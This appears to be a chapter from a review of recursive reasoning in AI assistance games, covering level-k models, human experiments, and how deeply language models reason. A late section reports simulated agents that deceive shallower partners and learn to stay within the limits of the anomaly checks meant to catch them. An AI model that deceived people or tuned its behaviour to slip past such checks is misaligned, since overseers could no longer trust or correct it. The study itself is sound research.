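AssistanceZero avoids deep recursion by training with a simulated person who barely thinks about the assistant. Economists limit recursion more generally with level-k models. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else, and a player at any higher level best responds to someone exactly one level below. The recursion stops at level 0, as it does in a finitely nested I-POMDP.

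*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) traces level-k models to work by Stahl and Wilson and by Nagel in the mid-1990s. The models were meant to describe how people play a game they have never seen before. Their play often differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which every player predicts the others correctly. Level-k players above level 0 choose sensibly given their beliefs, but those beliefs are usually wrong because each player assumes that everyone else is one level below them.

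Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, made the beliefs more realistic. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a level-$k$ player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the share of players who are really at level $h$, the level-$k$ player believes that the share is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k$$

and 0 for level $k$ and above. Players thus judge the relative numbers of less sophisticated players correctly, but overlook anyone who thinks as far ahead as they do. The shares follow a Poisson distribution,

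$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

where $\tau$ is the average level. With $\tau = 1.5$, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. Camerer and colleagues chose a distribution that thins out in this way because each further step requires more working memory.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard test is a guessing game, also known as the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so no one has a reason to guess more than 67. If everyone realizes this, no one has a reason to guess more than about 45, and so on down to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

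In the level-k model, level-0 players choose at random and average 50. Level 1 guesses two thirds of 50, level 2 guesses two thirds of that, and level $k$ guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$. In the cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so the player expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7.

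| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.3 |

The guesses in the right-hand column level off because the beliefs of deeper thinkers get closer to the truth. The average guess in this population is 33.5, so the target, two thirds of the average, is 22.3. If the same shares of players made the level-k guesses, the average would be 30.3 and the target 20.2. A level-2 player would then come closer than anyone at a higher level, and the error would grow with each level above that.

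*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) covers both models with one parameter, $p$, by multiplying the weight a level-$k$ player gives each lower level $h$ by $p^{k-h}$. Setting $p = 1$ gives the cognitive hierarchy, and as $p$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to level $k-1$, as in the level-k model.

### How much computation does a level take?

If a two-player game is given as a payoff table with $m$ actions for each player, finding a best response takes about $m^2$ operations, because the computer has to average the payoff of each action over the other player's $m$ actions. Computing what a level-$k$ player does requires $k$ best responses. With 101 actions and ten levels, this is about 100,000 operations, which a computer can do almost instantly.

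In a game with many steps, finding each best response requires solving a planning problem. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which all players see the full state. When a level-$k$ agent assumes that the others are all at level $k-1$, each planning problem is an MDP, and the computation grows only linearly with $k$, as in I-POMDP Lite.

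If the players see only part of the state, computing each best response means solving a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard. The hidden state must also include whatever the lower-level player remembers, so the problem can grow with each level. Stopping at level 2 replaces an infinite regress with two planning problems, but either may be too hard to solve.

A mixture of levels creates hidden information even when everyone sees the state, because an agent can't see which level the other player is at. An exact best response to the mixture therefore requires solving a POMDP. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with an approximation called QMDP. For each lower level $\iota$, the computer solves the MDP in which the other player is known to be at that level. This gives the value $Q_\iota(s,a)$ of each action, and the agent then picks

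$$\arg\max_a \sum_{\iota} g_\iota\, Q_\iota(s,a)$$

where $g_\iota$ is its probability for level $\iota$. This amounts to assuming that the agent will know the other player's level from the next step onwards. An agent that plans this way sees no value in an action whose only benefit is to reveal the level. In the kitchen, a robot unsure whether the person was signalling would never wait a step to find out.

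The framework also revises $\tau$ during play. The agent starts with a gamma distribution for $\tau$ with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose average is $a/b$. After $m$ rounds in which the other player acted at levels $k_1, \ldots, k_m$, the new estimate is

$$\tau' = \frac{a + k_1 + \cdots + k_m}{b + m}$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the estimate starts at 1.5. If the other player acts at levels 2, 2, 1 and 3, it rises to 11/6 (about 1.83). Each revision changes the weights on the lower levels and therefore the best responses, so the agent has to solve the MDPs again. The formula also requires the agent to know which level produced each action, which is impossible when two levels produce the same action. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

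### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose the best action, even given their own beliefs. Quantal response models allow for this by making better actions more likely instead of certain. In the most common version, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\mu}}{\sum_{a'} e^{u(a')/\mu}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\mu$ is the amount of noise. When $\mu$ is close to 0, the player almost always picks the best action, and when it is very large, the player chooses at random. If two actions are worth 20 and 22 and $\mu = 2$, the player picks the better one 73% of the time.

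In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone chooses in this way and has beliefs about the others that are correct on average. Departures from Nash equilibrium are then due to noise, whereas in level-k models they are due to mistaken beliefs. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) combines the two explanations, showing that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a model in which players choose noisily and underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. Its experiments found evidence of noise and, in some games, of this underestimation too.

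Noise adds little computation, since the planner needs the same expected payoffs with or without it. It also helps a machine interpret surprising behaviour. If every level always plays a strict best response, an action that no level would choose has probability 0, and Bayes' rule is undefined. With noise, every action has a positive probability at every level.

### What people do in experiments

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 per round. When the target was two thirds of the average, 67 people took part, and their first guesses averaged 36.7. Other groups played with a target of half the average. Nobody in either version guessed 0 in the first round. Almost half of the first guesses were close to those of level 1 or 2, and no more than 10% were at level 3 or above.

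The best first guess in the two-thirds groups would have been about 25, which is close to the level-2 guess. Many people therefore played almost as well as possible against the actual group, and someone who guessed 0 would have lost.

The average guess fell in every later round, and by the fourth round it was between 3 and 17, depending on the group. Nagel found that people were not reasoning more deeply as the guesses fell. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common guess was still about two steps down. People mostly adjusted their guesses in whichever direction would have helped them the last time.

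Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ from 24 guessing-game data sets, and the median was 1.61. The estimates were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. About 60 estimates from other kinds of games had a median of 1.55, and half of them were between 0.98 and 2.21. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted every data set from these other games better than Nash equilibrium did.

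A single guess is weak evidence of how someone thinks, because a person might pick 22 for many reasons. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) therefore gave each participant 16 games, designed so that different ways of reasoning would lead to clearly different guesses. They also recorded what information people looked up before guessing. They concluded that most participants understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but that many had simplified models of what others would do. A level-k model explained the predictable part of their departures from equilibrium.

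Arad and Rubinstein designed a game in which level-k reasoning comes naturally. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who isn't thinking about the other player would make the obvious request of 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. The table compares the choices of 108 economics students with the equilibrium, in which players randomize.

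| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% |

Almost three quarters of the students chose a number corresponding to levels 1 to 3, and most of these explained their choice by the same step-by-step reasoning. Those who asked for 16 or less often described their choice as a guess, and only one student described four steps. Against these opponents, a request of 18 (level 2) earned 20.4 shekels on average, 17 earned 23, and 16 earned 22.4, so students who stopped at level 2 would have earned more by going one or two steps further.

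In all of these games, players choose once and simultaneously, but an assistance game unfolds over many steps, and there is less evidence about games of that kind. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data on signalling games, in which one player's action can reveal private information to the other. They estimated $\tau$ at less than 1 in these games, and suggest that interpreting signals takes up working memory that people would otherwise use for further steps of reasoning. If so, people may reason less deeply in assistance games than in guessing games, since the person in an assistance game also reveals private information through her actions.

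Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, applied the model to two firms that choose how much to produce and when to commit to it. For realistic values of $\tau$, the model rules out the textbook outcome in which one firm commits first to a large output and the other adapts. A firm that moves first may still produce more than it would if both moved together, but less than a textbook leader.

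In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019), ten people each thought of a word and answered yes-or-no questions from a program designed to identify it. One version assumed that each answer depended only on the word in question, while the other assumed that the user had a model of the program and chose answers to steer its next question. Users did better with the second version, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. This suggests that people plan around a machine's learning, at least when told to help it, though the study was too small to show how deeply they reason.

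### Does a person have a level?

If people had a fixed level, an assistant could measure it once and rely on it afterwards. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this by having the same people play two families of games: four new games about undercutting an opponent, and a set of games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford. People's levels in the two families were not correlated. If Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family, this didn't even predict which of them would reason more deeply in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other.

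Georganas and colleagues point out that such a result could mean either that people don't reason by repeated best responses, or that they do but the number of steps varies in a way that is hard to predict.

Supporters of these models can reply that predicting a population doesn't require individuals to have fixed levels. Camerer and colleagues found that one value of $\tau$ per data set usually fitted almost as well as a separate value for each game. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to predict a crowd's average guess, but it is less helpful for an assistant that has to interpret one person's actions.

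Another objection is that the modeller has to choose level 0, which determines every level above it. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, complain that adjusting level 0 to each game without general rules resembles "doing theory with a dummy variable". Arad and Rubinstein describe a hide-and-seek game for which one analysis assumed a particular level 0 and classified many players as level 3 or 4. Another researcher studied the players' own arguments and found that they had no common starting point and that few took more than two steps.

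The definition of level 0 also affects the robot's estimate in the kitchen example. The earlier estimate of 73% for a sandwich depended on the person picking at random among the ingredients her recipe still needs. If she picks at random among all four actions, as level 0 is usually defined, the robot learns nothing from her choice of bread and its estimate stays at 50%.

Even when level 0 is obvious, the best-response steps may not describe what people do. Goeree and colleagues put the amounts from the 11–20 game in a row of ten boxes and gave the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. With the amounts in ascending order, this is the original game, and 77% of choices were at levels 1 to 3, as before. In another version, 20 stayed on the far right, but the other amounts descended from 19 on the far left to 11. The level-k model predicts the same boxes as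 before, so a level-1 player should take the 11 next to the 20. Many people chose 19 instead, although it was nine steps away from 20.

These people were probably not reasoning nine steps deep. Choosing 19 instead of 20 gives up only one point for a chance at a 20-point bonus. Choosing 11, the level-1 choice, gives up nine points, so it beats a safe 20 only if the other player picks 20 more than 45% of the time. Only 27% of choices were 20, so choosing 11 earned less on average than a safe 20. When Goeree and colleagues asked participants what they expected others to do, most spread their predictions over three to seven boxes.

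Goeree and colleagues replaced the best responses with noisy ones and assumed that players expect others to be noisy too. They estimated this model from the original game, and it predicted choices in the rearranged versions well. The model keeps the levels but drops the assumption that players are certain about what players one level below will do.

The number of steps people take also depends on the stakes and the opponent. In one guessing game, raising the prize from $1 to $4 roughly doubled Camerer and colleagues' estimate of $\tau$, though only 14 people played for the higher prize and the margins of error overlap. Camerer and colleagues also report that asking people what they expect others to do sometimes increases the number of steps. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between people and language models, describes an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes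 in which people guessed significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

A person who acts at level 2 may therefore be able to reason further but see no benefit in it, or may expect the other player to stop at level 1. Experiments that record only choices don't show how many steps of reasoning someone is capable of. They also provide little evidence of how the same person would treat a robot, which people may expect to be more or less sophisticated than another human.

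The models also fail to explain some equilibrium play, whatever the value of $\tau$. In three matrix games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, many people played the equilibrium strategy although no number of steps from a random level 0 leads to it. Camerer and colleagues suggest assuming that some level-0 players choose the equilibrium directly, which again means adjusting level 0 to fit the data.

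Despite these problems, predicting how people start to play can be useful even if they later learn. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* argues that level-k models help to predict which outcome a group will settle on when the outcome depends on its early choices. In the kitchen, early choices might affect which of the two signalling conventions is adopted.

### How deeply do language models reason?

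Language models tend to play closer to equilibrium than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed about 18 in guessing games and people guessed about 37. If the target is two thirds of the average, the best guess against people who average 37 is about 25, so these models would have overestimated how deeply their opponents reason.

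Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a game where four players could contribute to a shared pot over ten rounds, people's contributions declined as they saw what others did, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models didn't cut their contributions even when the instructions identified the last round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. Teo concludes that in a familiar type of game, these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning that depends on their size, instead of working out a level from the situation.

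Memorization is a concern in most such tests because training data probably includes decades of writing about the standard games. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) notes that existing studies examine whether models behave strategically without isolating the mechanism. Models have also done less well in Colonel Blotto, a game with no simple progression of answers. Players divide their forces among several battlefields and have to anticipate a wide range of opposing plans. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament in which more than 200 people systematically outperformed the strategies submitted by language models.

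Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built games that make memorized answers less useful and levels easier to identify. Some earlier tests used games in which different levels lead to the same action. For instance, if two players divide a pile of items, the best response to any claim is to take the rest, so level 2 claims the same amount as level 0. In the new games, each level up to at least 9 leads to a different action.

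Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They either described the opponent's level to the model or showed it only 30 of the opponent's past moves, with a little noise. The table shows how often the four models chose exactly the right action when this required one to ten steps of reasoning.

| Game | Opponent's level described | Only past moves shown |
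|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| 11–20 game for five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in each row of the middle column. It usually stopped one step short when the task required more than four steps. Its individual best responses were nearly always correct, and counting answers within one level of the target would raise its accuracy to over 90% in every game. Zhang and Sarkar also cite an earlier replication of the Costa-Gomes and Crawford games, which found that models trained to reason averaged close to three steps, compared with fewer than two for people.

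The models had much more trouble working out an opponent's level from its behaviour. In the auction, most of their answers were only one level off, but in the game about shares, counting such answers as correct barely raised accuracy. All four models did better in trials where their written reasoning covered what the opponent expected them to do, with DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy rising from 10% to 21%. An assistant usually has to infer a person's level from behaviour too, because people don't say how many steps ahead they are thinking.

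## What goes wrong when the recursion is cut short?

An assistant that stops the recursion after a few steps may misread the person it is helping. Seuken and Zilberstein conjecture that, in the worst case, finite nesting can fall arbitrarily far short of the best joint policy. In some assistance games, however, three steps are enough for an optimal result.

### When three steps are enough

Lazarski and Fisac describe such games in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They build a short hierarchy much like a level-k model:

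- **H0** is a literal human, who pursues her goal and ignores the robot.
- **R1** is a literal robot, which assumes that the person is H0.
- **H2** is a pedagogic human, who assumes that the robot is R1.
- **R3** is a pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is H2.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block, and the robot sees where she put it before adding the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

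Suppose the robot starts with a probability $b$ that she wants the wide shape. If she does, H0 always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is equally good, so H0 picks the side half the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, its probability for the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A prior of 0.2 therefore rises only to 1/3. The calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake, so making her more rational could not raise the probability further. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It appears whenever an action is among the best for more than one goal.

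At 1/3, R1 still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she starts with a block on top instead, R1 puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it from this robot.

H2 chooses her block by predicting how R1 will respond. R1 sometimes makes mistakes, following the quantal response formula from the previous section. With $b = 0.2$ and a noise level of $\mu = 1$, H2 expects these rewards:

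| Her block | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If H2 wants the tall shape, she now does better to put a block on top than at the side, because this makes R1 surer of her goal and less likely to make a mistake. She therefore puts her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. R3 expects this, so it knows her goal after one move, whatever its prior was. In the kitchen example, two signalling conventions were equally good, so the players had no basis for choosing one. Here, both players can work out the same convention by starting from H0, provided that they imagine H0 in the same way.

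This signal depends on R1's mistakes. If R1 always chose its best action, a person who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 points either way and have no reason to prefer the top. With $\mu = 0.1$, the advantage of the top shrinks from 0.44 points to 0.0025, and H2 must be precise enough to act on that difference. The proof handles this by assuming that the person makes no mistakes.

R3 and H2 are an optimal pair if the game meets two conditions. First, H2 must never have the same best action under two different goals. Second, after her signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better than that, so further levels of reasoning can't help. Checking the conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

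The first condition can't hold if there are more goals than actions, as in the kitchen with ten recipes. Lazarski and Fisac leave this case to later work and note that one round of such reasoning is not optimal in general.

### When the person is not teaching

R3 interprets people correctly only if they behave like H2. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: treating a teacher as literal, or treating a literal person as a teacher. With a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the pair in the block example builds the right shape this often:

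| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when the person is pedagogic. But a literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average only if more than half of people are pedagogic. If the prior probability of the wide shape is above 1/3, the two robots place their blocks identically.

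Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every game with a shared reward. Let $H_L$ and $H_P$ be the literal and pedagogic person, $R_L$ and $R_P$ the literal and pragmatic robot, and $U$ the expected reward. Then

$$U(H_P, R_P) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_P)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. This is true even if she teaches imperfectly, as long as her efforts don't make things worse.

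The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and how large the gaps are.

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or subtracted 2 points per step, giving eight possible sets of rules. In the literal condition, participants earned money only for their own moves. In the other condition, they were also told that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The robots then had to infer the rules from the routes.

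As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. This contradicts the ranking and didn't happen with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the model of them.

One difference is that some people in the teaching condition behaved more as the literal model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation,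 so something else about real teachers must also have reduced its accuracy, but the cause can't be determined from the experiment.

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. A model that allowed each action to be partly literal and partly pedagogic predicted the routes much better, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring the rules. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model that predicts actions better doesn't always infer goals better.

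| Her first pick | Sandwich (3 meals) | Soup (6 meals) |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 2 | 0 |
| Meat | 1 | 2 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for sandwiches, but for soup it swaps the probabilities of meat and tomatoes, giving meat 2/3. Model A gives the nine picks four times the probability that model B does. But if the robot assumes that the recipes are equally common, then whenever she starts with meat, model A gives each recipe a probability of 1/2, whereas model B gives soup 2/3. She was making soup in two of those three cases, so model B is better for inferring the recipe.

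Soup was really twice as common as sandwiches, so the prior was wrong, and model B does better because its own error happens to offset that one. With the correct prior, model A would be better at both tasks. But a robot's model of a person is likely to contain several errors, and correcting one can expose the effects of others it had been offsetting.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is. In the block example, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot, but she can get either shape from the pragmatic one once she understands how it responds. They haven't tested this theoretical argument with people. It is compatible with the experiment, because the participants gave their demonstrations without seeing a robot's response, so they had no chance to notice a misunderstanding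 and adapt. We don't yet know whether ordinary users would learn the signals quickly enough to benefit.

### Ten confirmations are not common knowledge

In the block example, the robot needs only a few levels of reasoning. In other games, no finite number of levels leads to the same behaviour as common knowledge, where both players know a fact, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. The standard example is *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), which resembles the two generals and their messenger. The numbers below come from a version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007).

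Two players each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each earns θ. A player who attacks alone earns θ − 1, and a player who doesn't attack earns 0. At the start, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, which confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

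If it were common knowledge that θ is 0.4, attacking together would be an equilibrium. To make an attack worthwhile, a player has to believe that the other will attack with probability at least 0.6. With the messages, neither player ever reaches that point:

1. **Player 1 sees that θ is −0.4.** Attacking loses points whatever player 2 does, so player 1 doesn't attack.
2. **Player 2 has received nothing.** Either θ is −0.4, which has probability 1/2, or the first message got lost, which has probability 1/4. The chance that player 1 won't attack is therefore at least 2/3, and player 2 doesn't attack.
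3. **Player 1 has sent a message but received no confirmation.** The message is twice as likely to have got lost as the confirmation. So there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 has received nothing and won't attack, and player 1 doesn't attack.
4. **Player 2 has confirmed the first message but heard nothing more.** The confirmation probably got lost, which would leave player 1 in the position of step 3. Player 2 doesn't attack.

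The same argument applies to every later message. After ten messages, both players know that θ is 0.4, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for several levels, but they still don't attack.

More reliable messages wouldn't solve the problem. Even if only one in a million got lost, a player waiting for a confirmation should think it slightly more likely that their last message was lost than that the reply was, because a reply is sent only if the message arrives. The other player would then attack with a probability of at most about 1/2, which is still less than 0.6.

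Players who cut the recursion short can do better here. Suppose a level-0 player attacks whenever they know that θ is 0.4. A level-1 player then attacks once their computer has handled at least two messages, sent or received. A level-2 player needs three, and a level-$k$ player needs $k+1$. Two level-2 players can therefore coordinate after a short exchange, while two players who follow the argument to the end never attack.

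### Beliefs nobody could measure

In the second half of the example, Weinstein and Yildiz replace the value −0.4 with 1.2 and leave everything else unchanged. Player 1 now attacks on seeing 1.2, because that earns points even if Player 2 doesn't attack. A Player 2 who has received no message thinks Player 1 probably saw 1.2, and so attacks too. By the same reasoning, both players attack after any number of messages. Players who have exchanged ten messages in this game and players who have exchanged ten in the original know the same things about θ and about each other for many levels, but only those in the new game attack. This makes the second half more troubling for anyone who wants to predict behaviour.

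Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in a very broad class of games. An action is rationalizable if a player could sensibly choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. For any rationalizable action and any number of levels, say 50, there is another set of beliefs that is almost identical up to level 50 but makes that action the player's only rationalizable choice. An observer who knew everyone's beliefs to that depth could still not tell which of the rationalizable actions a player would take. Game theorists have proposed many stricter rules for selecting among these actions, but the theorem implies that a rule's prediction is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it already holds for every rationalizable action. If there is only one rationalizable action to begin with, small errors make no difference.

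The proof assumes that, for every action, the players can't entirely rule out payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever others do. Penta (2013) objects that this is often an unnecessarily demanding test, since it gives up all common knowledge about payoffs. In the kitchen, there would have to be a conceivable recipe for which the person should reach for bread whatever the robot does, and likewise for every other action. A designer who can safely exclude such cases may be able to predict more.

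The result also depends on what counts as a small error. In the second game, the value 1.2 has a probability of one half at the start, and the players rule it out only later. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if such unusual payoffs had to be unlikely from the start, they could still construct a game in which nobody attacks, but not one in which everybody has to attack. They argue that the players' beliefs after the messages are what matter when there is no agreed starting point, as when two strangers meet. An assistant and a new user are in much the same position.

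### When one player reasons more deeply

In an assistance game, the players share a reward, so one who reasons more deeply has no motive to exploit the other. If their rewards differ, the deeper reasoner can gain by exploiting the other. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated 12-round game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and otherwise both get nothing.

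The receiver has a depth of 0, so it has beliefs about the sender but none about the sender's beliefs. It considers two kinds of sender. One starts with an offer close to zero, raises it after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. The receiver can push this sender's offers up by rejecting the first few. The other makes random offers. Rejecting these doesn't raise later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

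A sender with a depth of 1 can predict how the receiver will interpret its offers. It begins with a fairly generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is as likely to make one sequence of offers as any other, so a run of low offers isn't evidence that the sender isn't random. The receiver can use Bayes' rule only to shift probability among the models it already considers, and none of them describes a sender who plans around the receiver's beliefs. The deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

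The deceiver is just as helpless against an opponent who reasons one level deeper. In a second, zero-sum game, a depth-1 player successfully bluffed a depth-0 opponent, but a depth-2 opponent recognized the bluff and exploited it. The depth-1 player attributed this to random mistakes and kept losing.

Reasoning more deeply is an obvious defence, but it takes more computation, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* suggests that the benefits level off. In the paper's simulated market, a depth-1 buyer hides which item she prefers, and a depth-2 seller responds by distrusting almost everything buyers do. This leaves a depth-3 buyer with little room for further tricks, so she behaves much like the depth-1 buyer. The same distrust means that the seller learns little from an honest buyer.

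An agent can also reason too many levels deep for its partner. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of waving to a friend in the street who doesn't wave back because they haven't seen you. With one more level of reasoning, you might conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, and with another, that the friend followed you there to upset you. In the model, an agent assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level below it, so it attributes plans to partners who have none. In simulations, these agents mistook sincere partners for tricksters and lost rewards as a result. The researchers propose this as a possible mechanism behind paranoia, though simulated agents can't establish that it operates in patients.

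A pragmatic robot that reads a literal person's first block as a signal makes the same kind of mistake, without the suspicion. An agent that considered all the lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy, could recognize simpler partners. But Alon points out in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that this is still computationally demanding.

### Noticing that something is wrong

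Alon, Barnby and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require deeper reasoning. Their agent, the ℵ-IPOMDP, keeps its shallow model of the other player but checks whether what it sees fits any of the types it knows. It runs two checks for each type:

- **Typical behaviour.** The agent simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, the agent rules out the type.
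- **Expected reward.** The agent also simulates what it should have earned by now against that type, and rules the type out if its actual total is far outside that range.

Once every type has failed, the agent concludes that it is facing someone it can't model and switches to a fixed fallback. In the game with offers, it rejects everything from then on, so neither player earns any further reward. A sender that reasons more deeply can foresee this and has a reason to avoid it, so the threat can work even if the agent doesn't understand the trick.

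In the simulations where the researchers tracked the players' total earnings, the mechanism reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The receiver's gain depended heavily on the sender and on how strict the checks were. One deceptive sender insisted on keeping at least 10% of the money, and the other at least 50%.

| Sender | Receiver's average per round without the checks | With the checks |
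|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, keeps at least 10% | 0.1 | About 0.2 at the best settings |
| Deceptive, keeps at least 50% | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only at the loosest setting |
| Genuinely random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest setting, less at stricter ones |

Against the greedier sender, most settings triggered the fallback early, and both players ended up with less. The random sender often set off the alarm even though it did nothing wrong. Over the course of a game, the probability of a false alarm was just under one half at the loosest setting and close to 1 at the strictest. No setting was best against all three senders, and the agent doesn't know in advance which one it will meet.

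The deceptive senders also adapted to the checks. They knew how the checks worked, so they varied their offers and were generous just often enough to stay within the limits, until this no longer benefited them. The reward check has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a partner who gives the agent much more than it expects can also trigger the fallback.

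## Can an assistant infer the values of a person with limited reasoning?

People have limited time and memory too. If an assistant assumes that someone plans better than they do, it can mistake a failure to think ahead for a preference. To avoid this, the assistant has to know something about how the person reasons, which it can't fully learn by watching them.

### Can people play the optimal policy?

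The tractable cognition thesis, which Iris van Rooij set out in 2008, holds that people can only have mental abilities that a mind could exercise in a realistic amount of time. Van de Pol and colleagues adopt a more specific version, in which a theory of a mental ability is plausible only if the problem it describes is fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that tend to be small in practice.

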